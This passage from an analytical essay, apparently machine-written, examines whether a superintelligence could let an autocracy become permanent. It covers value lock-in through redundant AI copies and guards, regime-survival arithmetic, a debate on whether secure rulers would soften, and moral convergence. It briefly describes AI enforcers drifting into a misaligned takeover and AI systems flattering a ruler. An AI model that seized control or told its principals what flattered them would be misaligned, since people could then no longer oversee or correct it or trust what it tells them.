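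Hitler's own mistakes, such as declaring war on the United States, led to the foreign defeat that destroyed his regime. Stalin also made a mistake when he ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade. Officials in such regimes are afraid to report bad news because doing so sounds disloyal. An honest AI would report it anyway. A ruler who already had a decisive advantage over every other state could also survive more mistakes than Hitler could.

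Economic failure is a more disputed cause. Djuve and colleagues found a strong link between poverty and popular uprisings, but Caplan observes that Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions. Poverty may mainly endanger governments that are unwilling or unable to kill on that scale. With an automated economy, the regime would be rich anyway and would no longer need its subjects' work. In an essay quoted on the economics site Econlib, George Orwell predicted that a slave empire would not endure because slavery was no longer "a stable basis for human society". That prediction is much less reassuring if machines do the work instead of slaves.

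Caplan argues that loss of belief did more than hunger to end Soviet rule. Senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and in 1985 they appointed Mikhail Gorbachev when they could have insisted on a hard-liner. A regime can keep its officials from making such comparisons by isolating the country, as North Korea has done, but then it learns little from abroad and falls behind its rivals. A world government would not face this dilemma because there would be no other countries to envy or fall behind. A single country with a superintelligence might avoid it too, since it could make its own discoveries behind closed borders, and its AI enforcers would not lose faith in the regime if they saw that people elsewhere lived better.

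### How an AI could preserve a ruler's values

Values can be locked in while the rest of society keeps changing. *AGI and Lock-in*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines lock-in as a sharp fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will eventually turn out. The CCP could let music, cities and even its own offices change for a million years while ensuring that nobody who rejected its supremacy ever gained power. MacAskill adds that a system would be locked in even if the people in charge remained able to change it, as long as they never chose to.

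Past rulers could not make their wishes permanent because they had to leave them to people who did not share them. A constitution preserves its authors' words, but later judges and officials decide what they mean. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that AI could preserve the meaning as well, and that AI institutions could competently pursue almost any fixed set of values for at least millions of years.

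In MacAskill's summary of the argument, the ruler's engineers first train an AI to understand the constitution and to want to enforce it. They then give it control of the army and the police, or build every military and police robot to obey the same constitution. They store copies of the AI in many places so that no single attack or accident can destroy them all. The working copies will change as they learn, so the engineers regularly restart the original and have it check that its successors still have the same goals.

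Accurate storage is the easy part. An AI's values lie in its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a computer can copy numbers exactly. Suppose that seven vaults each hold a copy, and that in each vault any given bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between inspections. At each inspection a machine compares the copies and restores the version that most of them share. An error gets through only if at least four vaults have the same bit wrong, and the chance of that is about

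35 × (10⁻⁶)⁴ = 3.5 × 10⁻²³,

where 35 is the number of ways to choose four vaults out of seven. Even if the AI consisted of ten trillion bits, the chance of any error surviving an inspection would be about one in three billion.

This works only if the vaults fail independently. A mistake in the original training would be in all seven, and the inspections would preserve it. AI guards that watch one another have the same weakness. If an argument could convince one guard that the constitution no longer applied, it would probably convince a thousand identical guards. The engineers could build guards of several different designs, but then the guards might disagree about what the constitution required.

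The theory of lock-in is young. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, one of its best-known advocates, called his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* later gave a much fuller argument, but nobody has observed an institution of the kind it describes.

### The arithmetic of permanence

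If a regime has the same chance h of ending each year, its chance of surviving n years is (1 − h)ⁿ. It has even odds of lasting

n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − h)

years, which is close to 0.693 / h when h is small. With a 1 per cent chance of ending each year, a regime has even odds of lasting 69 years. At one in a million, it has even odds of lasting about 693,000 years, more than twice as long as our species has existed.

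As a rough baseline, between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's regimes broke down in a typical year between 1880 and the First World War, according to Djuve and colleagues, and about 20 per cent did in the revolutionary year of 1848. A regime with a constant 5 per cent annual risk of breakdown has even odds of lasting about 14 years, and one with a 20 per cent risk, about three. To get its annual risk down to one in a million, an autocracy would have to be 10,000 times as secure as regimes were in the calmest of those years, when about 1 per cent broke down.

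We can take this seriously without being confident that it is possible. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that superintelligence would leave the regime's yearly risk of falling at 1 per cent or reduce it to one in a million. The regime then has nearly even odds of lasting 10,000 years, because it will almost certainly survive that long if the lower figure is right. Using the average risk of about 0.5 per cent would greatly underestimate those odds, since a regime that faced that risk every year would have even odds of lasting only 138 years.

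Even with a one-in-a-million risk of losing power, a regime would almost certainly fall over a billion years. To be permanent, it would have to keep reducing the risk. MacAskill describes how a government secure for ten years could use them to secure the next twenty, then use those to secure the next forty. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. Suppose the chance of losing power is 10 per cent in the first period, 5 per cent in the second and 2.5 per cent in the third, and keeps halving. The government then has about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. If the chance stays at 10 per cent in every period, the government will eventually fall. But because each period is twice as long as the last, it still has a 12 per cent chance of surviving the first twenty periods, or about ten million years.

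In 2008, Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He raised this to 25 per cent if the number of independent countries fell to one, and lowered it to 0.1 per cent if the number did not fall. A regime with a 1 per cent risk of collapse each year would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years, so he clearly expected technology to make tyrannies far more secure than they had been.

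### Where the argument could fail

The AI that enforces the regime might not stay loyal. It would have to keep learning for as long as the world kept changing, and the original version used to check it might eventually be unable to understand it. An AI from 2040 might understand one from the year 5000 no better than James Madison would understand the source code of a trading program. The risk of disloyalty should be greatest early on. If science eventually discovers everything there is to discover, as MacAskill thinks possible, the AI enforcers will have little left to learn and no reason to change.

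An AI enforcer that failed in this way and stopped serving the ruler would not necessarily help his subjects, and it would already control the army. The autocratic future would then become a misaligned takeover, perhaps centuries after people had assumed that alignment was solved. Estimates of the chance that a state will lose control of its AI should therefore cover the whole period of its rule, not just the first few years.

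An immortal ruler might also change his mind, unless he altered it to prevent that. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who makes himself unable to doubt, or a party loyalist who proves his devotion by making it permanent. A leader might demand the same of his possible successors.

Caplan thought modern communications made it very unlikely that the first country to make a breakthrough in AI could keep its monopoly long enough to "realign world politics". If he was right, an autocracy could still become permanent, but it would exist alongside other independent states.

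### Several lasting powers, one of them a tyranny

An autocracy could become permanent without ruling the whole world. If the United States, Europe and China each had a superintelligence, and defence became much easier than attack, none could conquer the others. Castles and trenches once gave defenders an advantage, but attackers eventually found ways round them. MacAskill suggests that a defensive advantage could become permanent if it still held once there was nothing left to invent. The borders at that point might then last indefinitely, and a Chinese autocracy could lock in its rule at home.

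The three powers might even guarantee one another's survival by building all their military AIs to obey a common treaty and inspecting one another's systems to confirm it. This would prevent a terrible war, but it could also oblige the free powers never to help the people of the autocratic one.

Free neighbours have weakened tyrannies before, and Caplan's low estimate for a world of many countries depends on them doing so again. But they weakened them largely by disillusioning officials, and the regime would no longer depend on what its officials believed. The free powers could still take in refugees, broadcast across the border or pay the ruler to release prisoners, but they could do little for people he had designed to love him. If all three powers were totalitarian, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, even those influences would disappear, and each government could use its foreign enemies to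 keep its supporters fervent.

How much a surviving tyranny would matter depends on its size and what it did. On the scale used earlier, suppose that free powers worth 100 hold 90 per cent of the world's people and resources, and a tyranny worth 20 holds the rest. Weighted by those shares, the whole is worth 92. But if the tyranny tortured digital minds in such numbers that its value was −1,000, the whole would be worth −10, which is worse than extinction.

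Space could produce the same pattern on a much larger scale. MacAskill estimates that the Sun's entire output for a few minutes or hours could send small, fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. If settled systems were easy to defend, whoever reached them first could keep them. If many states and groups set out at about the same time, no single ruler could control them all. A free settlement a thousand light years away would be safe from a tyrant on Earth, but a small tyranny would also be safe from anyone trying to free its people.

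Distance would be less likely to divide an interstellar empire if one autocrat had launched it alone. Human governors so far from home would probably begin to rule for themselves, but he could send a copy of the same AI to every star. Each copy could carry out his wishes without waiting for orders, which might take 50,000 years to arrive.

### What a chance of change is worth

If humans went extinct, other beings might eventually take our place. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would develop a civilisation on Earth if most other mammals survived. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe. Together these estimates imply at least a 75 per cent chance that one or the other would replace us. They apply much better to extinction by pandemic than to a misaligned AI takeover, because the AI would still be there after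 killing us and would have reason to stop any new rival.

People who survive under an autocracy keep some chance of a better future of their own. Suppose that the future lasts N years and that each year brings a chance h of a lasting change from tyranny to freedom. The share of the future that people can expect to spend in freedom is

f = 1 − (1 − e^(−hN)) / (hN).

If tyranny is worth 20 and freedom 100, the whole future is worth 20 + 80f. The results for a future of a million years are:

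| Yearly chance of change | Share spent in freedom | Value of the future |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.99% | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 37% | 49 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.05% | 20 |

In the first case, the tyranny is a brief disaster and hardly affects the total. In the last, the chance of change adds almost no value, so only the quality of life under the tyranny matters. The result also depends on how far ahead one looks. Someone who cares only about the next hundred years would expect people to be free for 37 per cent of that time even if the yearly chance of change were 1 in 100.

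The fall of an autocracy does not always bring freedom. Geddes and colleagues found that more than half of the autocracies that broke down after 1946 gave way to another autocracy. This mattered less when the new dictator was as easy to remove as the old one, since people soon had another chance. But a usurper who captured the old ruler's superintelligence might be impossible to remove. Freedom also requires that some people still want it and have resources to use. If the ruler had designed his subjects to adore him and given every star to his heirs, his fall might change very little.

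The chance of change would therefore matter most in the early years, while the ruler still needed human help, had foreign rivals and had not settled space. This period could be short. By MacAskill's reasoning, the point of no return might come before the technology for permanent rule existed, because a government secure for long enough to develop that technology could then use it to make its rule permanent.

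Survivors of a misaligned takeover would also have some chance, but probably a smaller one. Nobody could inherit the AI's power, and the AI would have no human owner for them to persuade. They would have to hope that the AI made a mistake, that its goals drifted in their favour, or that an outside power arrived and treated them better.

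## Whether autocratic rule would soften under abundance and security

A permanent autocracy would be less frightening if its ruler grew kinder once nobody could threaten him. Some people who worry about AI expect exactly that. Their argument has four premises:

1. Rulers repress people mainly because they are afraid of losing power.
2. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would have little to fear.
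3. Generosity would cost him almost nothing, because machines would produce far more than he could use.
4. Most people, including most rulers, wish others at least a little more good than harm.

If all four are true, such a ruler would probably treat his subjects well.

Personalist rulers who lose power usually face exile, prison or death, so they have good reason to attack potential rivals first. This gives some support to the premise that autocrats repress out of fear. But fear cannot be the whole explanation, because Stalin and Mao killed millions while their regimes were very secure.

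A simple inequality shows how the last two premises work together. Suppose that a policy would give the ruler's subjects a benefit b and cost him c, and that he gives their welfare a weight w compared with his own. He adopts the policy if

wb > c.

A ruler who values $1,000 of benefit to his people as much as $1 of his own would spend at most $1 million on clinics worth $1 billion to them. But if machines can build the clinics at almost no cost to him, even slight concern for his people is enough for him to provide them. In an economy a thousand times the size of today's, a ruler who gave away 1 per cent of output could provide the present world population with ten times today's average income.

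Abundance would also make cruelty easier. If w is negative because the ruler hates some group, he will harm its members whenever the satisfaction is worth more to him than the resources he gives up, and those resources would be worth almost nothing to him. How a poor ruler treats his subjects depends on how much he cares about them, but when resources are almost unlimited, it matters more whether he wishes them well at all. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise.

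### A debate about secure power

In August 2026 two AI safety writers published a debate about this argument. They had exchanged about ten rounds of private drafts over a month, each strengthening his case against the other's, until both agreed to stop. Both would prefer that nobody built a superintelligence yet, or that it followed good values instead of one person's orders. They disagreed about whether obedient AI would be more dangerous if controlled by a few people or by many.

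The optimist argues that competition for power corrupts people and that secure power would improve them. Every past ruler could be overthrown and knew he would die. In this view, people behave better when they are safe and happy, and their characters change with their circumstances more than we usually think, so a ruler with nothing to fear, an honest adviser and centuries to think would tend to become a better person. The optimist also blames most deaths under past dictatorships on ignorance and incompetence, which a superintelligence could correct.

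His main historical example is Russian serfdom. He says that nobles exploited their serfs because freeing them would have been ruinous, that some of the worst abuses occurred when a noble was close to bankruptcy, and that sadism was rare. He admits that everything he knows about the period came from asking AI models, so the example illustrates his theory but does little to support it.

He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under one ruler at 90 to 99 per cent, and the chance of a very bad one at 1 to 10 per cent. The danger comes mainly from sadists and people without empathy. He thinks that fewer than 1 per cent of people are sadistic towards most other beings, but that such people are more common among the powerful. He says he is very uncertain and has found almost no other careful work on the question.

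His range is wide enough to change the conclusion. On the scale used earlier, where extinction is worth 0, suppose a good outcome is worth 80 and a horrific one −1,000. A 1 per cent chance of horror then gives the ruler's future an average value of about 69, while a 10 per cent chance makes it −28, worse than extinction. The two futures are equally good at about 7.4 per cent. Someone who puts the chance of horror above that could accept the optimist's whole account of human nature and still prefer extinction to rule by one person.

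His opponent argued from the record of elites that people in power usually treat others worse as the gap in power between them widens. The Belgians could restrain Leopold II, and he was a fairly good king to them. He was monstrous to the Congolese, who had no such check on him, though his character was the same. The opponent also pointed out that famines killed millions in India under British rule and ended after independence.

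The optimist replied that Leopold worked people to death because he wanted rubber, and that a ruler whose machines could make anything would have no reason to do so. His opponent had anticipated this, and noted that American settlers did not need Native Americans' labour either, yet this did not protect Native Americans. The settlers did want their land, so the optimist could say that scarcity explains this case too. But even a ruler with a whole galaxy would have to decide what to do with it. The opponent suggested that he might create new beings he liked better than us, or keep a few favourites and discard everyone else.

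Some cruelty has little to do with scarcity or fear. The opponent imagined a well-meaning ruler who used his power to "cure" gay people or to turn everyone into an ideal socialist citizen. Such a ruler might think he was helping his victims, and greater security would make it easier for him to continue. A reader of the debate worried that even a kind ruler might make life miserable for people he considered bad and describe the misery as an incentive to improve. The fourth premise is therefore too weak as it stands, because a ruler who wishes people well can still be badly wrong about what is good for them.

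The two also disagreed about how generous a ruler would be. The optimist said that ordinary people would be richer than ever if a ruler spent even 1 per cent of a rapidly growing economy on them. His opponent answered that rich countries could easily prevent homelessness and have not done so, which suggests a limit to how generous the powerful are. Homelessness also persists because of housing rules and disagreements about what works, so it is an imperfect measure of goodwill, but it does show that wealthy societies tolerate suffering they could afford to end.

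Neither man thought competition between several rulers would go well. The opponent expected the rulers who spent least on ordinary people to win. The optimist therefore preferred a single ruler, and thought giving everyone powerful AI would be even more dangerous, because somebody would use it to build a new weapon. His opponent expected defences to improve too, with one AI designing a cure for a virus that another had helped to make. This dispute affects which future we should aim for, but it doesn't change how a secure ruler would behave.

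### Comfort, status and flattery

Readers of the debate raised doubts about how having everything would affect a ruler. One argued that comfort makes people complacent. In this reader's view, much moral progress comes from hardship or from a feeling that something is wrong with one's life, and a superintelligence could offer endless distractions from that feeling. The reader compared the ruler to a three-year-old who gets every wish and faces no difficulty unless he asks for it, and who would be unlikely to grow into the best version of himself.

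Complacency might stop a ruler from improving, but it would not make him cruel. A lazy ruler who had told his AI at the start to keep everyone healthy and comfortable might do very little harm afterwards. A bad initial order that he never bothered to reconsider would be more dangerous.

Another reader pointed out that many people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them. A dictator might therefore keep controlling speech to protect his reputation long after he had stopped fearing a coup. The optimist accepted that status would still matter, but thought the easiest way to win admiration would be to give people good lives. He also thought people find losing an argument much less frightening than expecting their enemies to torture their families. He conceded that the ruler could have his AI make everyone admire him. The optimist did not think this would necessarily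 be very harmful in itself, but people who value the freedom to form their own opinions would disagree.

The ruler's opinions would depend on what his AI told him. The optimist expects a superintelligence to be honest unless the ruler orders it not to be, and thinks a ruler who had asked for flattery would find it hard to forget that he had. His opponent replies that rulers have always wanted yes-men and would choose an AI that flatters them. A ruler surrounded by praise might gradually come to see other people as less real than himself.

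The optimist partly concedes this. He expects leaders to keep collecting flatterers and avoiding people who ask painful questions, and he thinks some would tell their AI to flatter them. An autocrat could also ask for honesty about harvests and armies while forbidding any criticism of his character. He could then rule competently without receiving the moral correction that the optimistic argument depends on. It is also uncertain whether honest reflection would lead him to good values.

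### What happens when rulers no longer need their subjects

Critics of the optimistic argument think governments treat people well because states need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and people who are hungry, ignorant or angry make poor ones. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that we underestimate how much this dependence has kept states serving human interests, because we have never seen a state without it. Governments that needed skilled workers and motivated armies had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

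Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI could end this dependence in three parts of the state. If AI produces most of the economy's output, taxes will come from AI profits, and the government will gain little by educating its people. Machine soldiers and police will obey every order and have no families among the people the government harms. If AI systems write and apply the law, fewer officials will be able to show mercy or ignore a bad rule. States might automate simply to keep up with one another, so none of this requires a coup or an evil leader.

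The optimist accepts that these incentives would disappear but thinks a ruler's goodwill would be enough without them. Kulveit and colleagues show only that rulers would no longer have a practical reason to be kind, not that they would become cruel. The dispute therefore depends on how much past governments treated people decently out of goodwill and how much out of need.

Oil-rich autocracies offer a partial test, because their rulers get revenue from oil instead of from taxing their citizens. Treisman (2020), in *Economic Development and Democracy*, finds that the only countries ever to have had incomes above about $25,000 per person are developed democracies, a few dictatorships with enormous oil revenues, and Singapore. Until the 1970s, oil producers were about as democratic as other countries. Then prices soared and governments took control of the oil from international companies. Rulers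 could buy support with cheap petrol and state jobs, and they had more to lose by sharing power, since whoever took over the state could seize the wells. Oil also held back manufacturing, and with it the growth in education and in women's employment that might have produced demands for reform. But Treisman notes that oil has never impeded democracy in Latin America.

The Gulf monarchies, whose citizens are comfortable but politically silent, can be cited both for and against the view that autocratic rule would soften under abundance and security. The citizens' comfort is weaker evidence for softening than it seems, because a king may hand out state jobs from kindness or from fear of unemployed young men. If incorruptible machines guarded him, he would no longer have that fear, so his generosity would depend on kindness alone, and nobody knows how strong that motive is.

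Wealth from AI would resemble oil wealth in that a ruler could control its source and would need few people to exploit it. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of a "token tax" on AI, makes this comparison and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose their reason to care about citizens. But a ruler whom nobody could remove would be free to repeal the tax or keep the money. The tax would also make governments more dependent on revenue from AI, which is the kind of dependence the paper warns about.

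### Does wealth make autocracies more liberal?

Modernisation theory holds that economic development makes countries more democratic, because it produces educated citizens, independent businesses and organised workers that a dictator cannot easily command. Political scientists have tested the theory for decades and disagree about it, largely because they study different periods and use different methods.

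Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, asked whether rich countries are democratic because wealth brings down dictatorships or because democracies survive better once a country is rich. They followed 135 countries between about 1950 and 1990, leaving out six that lived mainly on oil. In countries with incomes above $6,055 per person, in 1985 prices, no democracy ever fell. The pattern for dictatorships was much less regular:

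| Income per person (1985 prices) | Yearly chance that a dictatorship became a democracy |
|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 0.7% |
| $2,001–3,000 | 2.8% |
| $5,001–6,000 | 6.4% |
| Above $7,000 | 3.3% |

Przeworski and Limongi concluded that wealth protects democracies but does little to create them. They warned against inferring too much from countries that became democratic after growing rich. If Taiwan's dictatorship had faced a 2 per cent chance of falling each year for reasons unrelated to wealth, it would still have had about even odds of falling between 1961 and 1995.

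The last row of the table covers only 30 years of dictatorship in total and a single transition, so the apparent decline in risk may be due to chance. Boix and Stokes (2003), in *Endogenous Democratization*, argued that few rich dictatorships were left to study because development had already ended most of the others. They extended the data back to 1850 and found that, before 1925, the yearly chance of a transition to democracy rose from under 5 per cent at an income of $1,000 to more than 20 per cent at $3,500. After 1945 it rose only from about 1 per cent to 6 per cent, over a much wider range of incomes. The estimated effect of income on the survival of post-war dictatorships roughly tripled when they left out oil-rich countries and those under Soviet control.

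Rich and poor countries differ in many ways besides income, and these differences could explain the whole correlation between income and democracy. In *Income and Democracy*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) therefore compared each country with itself over time. They asked, for example, whether Colombia became more democratic as it grew richer, instead of why it was less democratic than the United States. They found no link between income and democracy. They still found none when they used past savings rates and the incomes of trading partners to isolate changes in income that politics had probably not caused. They suggest that events over the past 500 years, such as different kinds of colonial rule, led some countries to become both rich and democratic and others to become neither.

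Other researchers dispute this result. Gundlach and Paldam (2008), in a comment also titled *Income and Democracy*, argue that the method was bound to make the effect of income look insignificant. *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures* finds that income does affect democracy, but differently in former colonies than in other countries. Boix (2011), in *Democracy, Development, and the International System*, still compared each country with itself over time but used data from the early nineteenth century onwards, and found that higher income did make democracy more likely.

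Boix also found that the effect depends on which great powers dominate the world. Democracies were most common when the leading powers were democratic, as after the Cold War, and rarest when they were autocratic, as under the Holy Alliance, which suppressed liberal revolts after the Napoleonic wars. This weakens the case that prosperity would liberalise a world under the CCP, because the only remaining great power would be autocratic.

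Timing may reconcile many of these findings. Treisman's 2020 review reports that income is a weak predictor of whether a dictatorship will fall in the next year but a much better one over twenty years. An autocracy with an income of $10,000 per person is 69 percentage points more likely to adopt at least minimally competitive elections within two decades than one with $1,000. Development seems to prepare a country for democracy, but something else has to trigger the change.

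If a dictatorship that has grown rich becomes more democratic, it usually does so after the ruler leaves. In *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover*, Treisman (2014) identified 21 dictators under whom income rose above $6,000 per person, in 1990 prices. Franco is the best-known example. Spain grew rich during his 36 years in power but remained a dictatorship, then became a full democracy within a few years of his death. On a 21-point scale, these countries' democracy scores fell by an average of 0.7 points while the dictators ruled and rose by 8.1 in the decade after they left.

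Four of these rulers left as part of a larger collapse. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's regime, and three others led Communist states in eastern Europe when the whole bloc was about to fall. Without those four, the average rise is still about 6 points.

Treisman explains the pattern partly by selection. Reformers tend either to democratise or to lose power quickly, so rulers who last are mostly determined opponents of reform. Even reformers make more reforms in their first year than later. Long-serving dictators become less likely to increase repression or start wars, which gives the optimist some support. But the optimist's theory requires a secure ruler to keep improving, and these rulers mostly seem to have stopped changing in either direction. Economic growth also helped them stay in power.

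Rich autocracies have usually opened up when a ruler died or was deposed, and a superintelligence might prevent both. It could also remove the ruling group's reason to share power. According to Boix, such a group accepts democracy when it expects to lose less from sharing power than it would spend on repression. Growth has helped by making the wealthy less afraid of redistribution, but obedient machines would make repression almost free, so even a very small expected loss could be enough for the group to refuse democracy.

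### China as it grew richer

China is the most important case for this comparison, and so far it has not democratized, even though its output per person has risen more than twentyfold since 1978. In 2005, Marginal Revolution's *Will a wealthier China democratize?* answered "Maybe not", citing an early version of the finding by Acemoglu and colleagues.

Autocratic rule in China relaxed most while the country was still poor. After Mao's death the party let people leave the communes, start businesses and increasingly choose their own jobs, and it stopped demanding constant displays of devotion. This fits Treisman's emphasis on changes of ruler better than the idea that wealth softens autocracy. The relaxation did not extend to political power. In 1989 the army killed protesters in Beijing, and in 2015, when the country was many times richer, the police rounded up hundreds of human rights lawyers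 and activists. In 2018 the legislature abolished the presidential term limit.

Modernisation theorists can answer that China is not yet rich enough to be evidence against their theory. In 2016 its income was still below $15,000 per person, and Treisman notes in his review that autocracy is common in that range. China was no more unusual than Iran or Uzbekistan. Mao's death is also still the only time China has lost a ruler with anything like Xi's personal power, so a ruler's departure has had little chance to trigger change.

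The optimist could add that the party has never felt secure, since its leaders remember how quickly the Soviet Union fell. That may well be true, but the party has no organised opposition, a large nuclear arsenal and the world's second-largest economy. If its leaders are still afraid, a ruler's sense of danger may depend as much on his habits of mind as on any real threat. A man who spent forty years surviving purges might keep looking for traitors even after his AI had correctly told him there were none.

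### A ruler without precedent

No ruler in any of these studies was both safe from everyone and independent of his people. Each of the historical rulers in this table still had something to fear and needed somebody's work:

| Ruler | Whom he had to fear | Whom he needed |
|---|---|---|
| Franco in Spain | Army officers, strikers, foreign governments | Workers, taxpayers, soldiers |
| King Faisal in Saudi Arabia | His own family, plotters in the army | Oil workers, soldiers, foreign protectors |
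| Leopold II in the Congo | Belgian politicians, foreign opinion | Congolese labourers, colonial troops |
| The CCP's leaders today | Rivals in the party, mass protest | Workers, officials, soldiers |
| An autocrat with an obedient superintelligence | Possibly nobody | Possibly nobody |

Their fears were realistic. A nephew shot Faisal dead in 1975, and the Belgian parliament took the Congo away from Leopold in 1908.

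The missing combination matters because safety removes a reason for a ruler to hurt people but independence removes a reason to help them, so the two might have opposite effects on how he treats them. Past rulers rarely gained much of one without some change in the other, so we cannot tell from their records how large each effect is. More data of the same kind would not help much, since even the richest oil monarch needs human guards. The modernisation studies also measure elections and limits on power, so they would miss a ruler who gave his people excellent lives but no vote.

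How people treat children and animals is a closer parallel than the evidence from politics. Optimists point out that most people are kind to their children and pets, whom they have little reason to fear. But people love their children and choose their pets, and an autocrat would feel no such bond with most of his subjects. Wild animals may be a better comparison, because we neither fear nor need most of them. A few people torment them and a few devote their lives to protecting them, but most hardly think about them and let others clear their habitat when the land is useful. A ruler who saw his subjects this way might leave them in comfort as long as he had no other use for their land.

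## Whether reflection would lead an autocrat to good values

An autocrat who neither feared nor needed his subjects would treat them according to his values. Those values might be poor when he took control, but he would have an AI adviser wiser than any philosopher and perhaps thousands of years to think. Some people therefore expect him to end up with good values wherever he started. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse report that a surprising number of their early readers thought this, which implies that even a global dictatorship could well produce a nearly ideal future. MacAskill adds in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* that some people who hold this view do not even believe in moral truths.

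The argument rests on moral convergence, the claim that people who start from different values would reach similar ones after enough good reflection. For the argument to hold, there must be a moral truth, or at least a set of values that thoughtful people would end up sharing, and the superintelligence must be able to find it. The ruler must then ask for it, accept an answer that conflicts with his current beliefs, and act on it. If each of these five conditions had an 80 per cent chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, all five together would have a 33 per cent chance.

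### Why people agree now

People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and many of their disputes are about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. These points do not by themselves show that humans share nearly the same values, or that better information would remove most of their differences.

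MacAskill and Moorhouse think much of this agreement comes from our limited technology. Health and wealth help with almost any aim, so people with different aims all want them. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want would both build hospitals today. If they could redesign life completely, though, the first might turn everyone into beings that felt constant bliss and wanted hardly anything, and the second might think such lives nearly worthless.

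They compare reflection to a partly random walk. Two people who set out from the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together, whichever way each of them went. After 100 miles, even a small difference in direction leaves them far apart. If every step is a metre long and its direction is completely random, the typical distance between two walkers after n steps is

√(2n) metres,

which is about 14 metres after 100 steps and about 1,400 metres after a million. Humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, so the closeness of people's values today is weak evidence about where a million years of thought would take them. But the comparison assumes that the ground is flat. If it sloped, walkers from many starting points might end up in the same valley.

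Past moral progress might be evidence of such a slope, since most of the world has come to reject slavery and to accept that women should vote. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer other explanations. Liberal values may have spread by luck, and might not have done so if Germany had won the Second World War. They may have spread because they suit industrial economies, in which case the trend could stop when human labour loses its value. Societies also press one another to conform. In 1890, under pressure from the American government, the Mormon church gave up polygamy after its president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* similarly argues that philosophers cannot use a historical trend towards agreement to defend the existence of moral truths unless they know what caused it.

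Slaves, workers and women won better treatment partly by organising, striking and persuading others. The roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter each day cannot do that, and digital minds that had learned to enjoy servitude would not want to. If moral progress has depended on victims who could make themselves heard, an autocrat who had silenced everyone would be unlikely to continue it.

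Defenders of convergence can reasonably reply that people often change their moral views for reasons that would have persuaded their earlier selves, and that they tend to move towards the views of intelligent people who have thought longer about a question. This suggests that reflection does not change views purely at random. But this pattern is much easier to observe among people from similar cultures, so it is weaker evidence about a ruler whose values start far from ours.

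### If there are moral truths

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover moral truths much as it would discover facts about physics, and everyone who asked would hear the same answer. The argument that reflection would lead an autocrat to good values is then most likely to fail at its later steps, because the ruler might not want to hear the answer or might not act on it.

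MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that moral truths, if there are any, would strike most people as very strange. For example, the AI might tell the ruler to hand most of the galaxy to minds he found repellent. Whether he obeyed would depend partly on how moral belief affects motivation. According to internalism, anyone who sincerely believes an act is wrong is at least somewhat less inclined to do it. The ruler would then have a motive to avoid learning the truth, much as people avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. According to the opposing view, externalism, he could believe what the AI told him and feel no urge to act, like someone who agrees he ought to give to charity but keeps his money.

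The optimist can answer that a ruler might ask moral questions out of curiosity, before he knew that the answers would require him to give anything up. If internalism is true, asking one honest question could be enough to change his values. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that he would be persuaded so easily, since an argument that would convince someone after a million years of thought may not move him at all today. They compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. Their objection is strong against sudden conversion but weaker against gradual change, because a ruler who lived for ten thousand years could follow the argument one step at a time, provided he wanted to continue.

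### If there are none

Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. In the simplest version of anti-realism, an outcome is better from your point of view if you prefer it. An autocrat's values would then need no correction by his own standards, and his subjects would have no reason to expect those standards to match theirs.

*On the limits of idealized values*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes a popular theory that you should value what an idealised version of you would value. On this theory, a ruler who misunderstood himself or the world could be wrong about what he should want. But different people's idealised selves might disagree.

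MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people would probably still disagree after reflection, because ethics involves so many open questions. Even two people who both decided to create as much happiness as possible would have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of mind produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best. Suppose there are ten such questions, each with four possible answers. Two people who chose at random would agree on all ten about one time in a million. Humans do not choose at random, but even if they had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each question, they would agree on all ten only 35 per cent of the time.

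Someone also has to choose the method of reflection, including which intuitions the ruler should keep, how much a theory's simplicity should count and how far he may move from his present views. The order of the arguments might matter too. An AI that began with the case for mercy could lead him to different values than one that began with the case for order, and he might be satisfied with the result either way.

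How much this matters depends on how many kinds of future count as good. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that only a few kinds come close to the best possible one, so small disagreements about values could make the future much worse. Someone content with a world of healthy, free and happy people can accept a much wider range of conclusions from the ruler.

### Would he ask, and would he listen?

A ruler has good reason to seek moral advice only if he wants to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Suppose that Alice helps the poor and thinks this is the best thing she could do. If she learned that something else was better, she might switch to it because she wants to do whatever is best (which philosophers call de dicto motivation), or she might carry on because she wants to help the poor in particular (de re motivation). A party leader who wants national greatness may sincerely believe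 that it is best for the world and still have no interest in finding out whether he is wrong.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think most people are closer to the first kind. They want various things, including power for themselves, and want more of these things. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and can tell them how to act on it, and a ruler could use a superintelligence in the same way. He might ask it to think for a million years about how to apply party doctrine but forbid it to question the doctrine.

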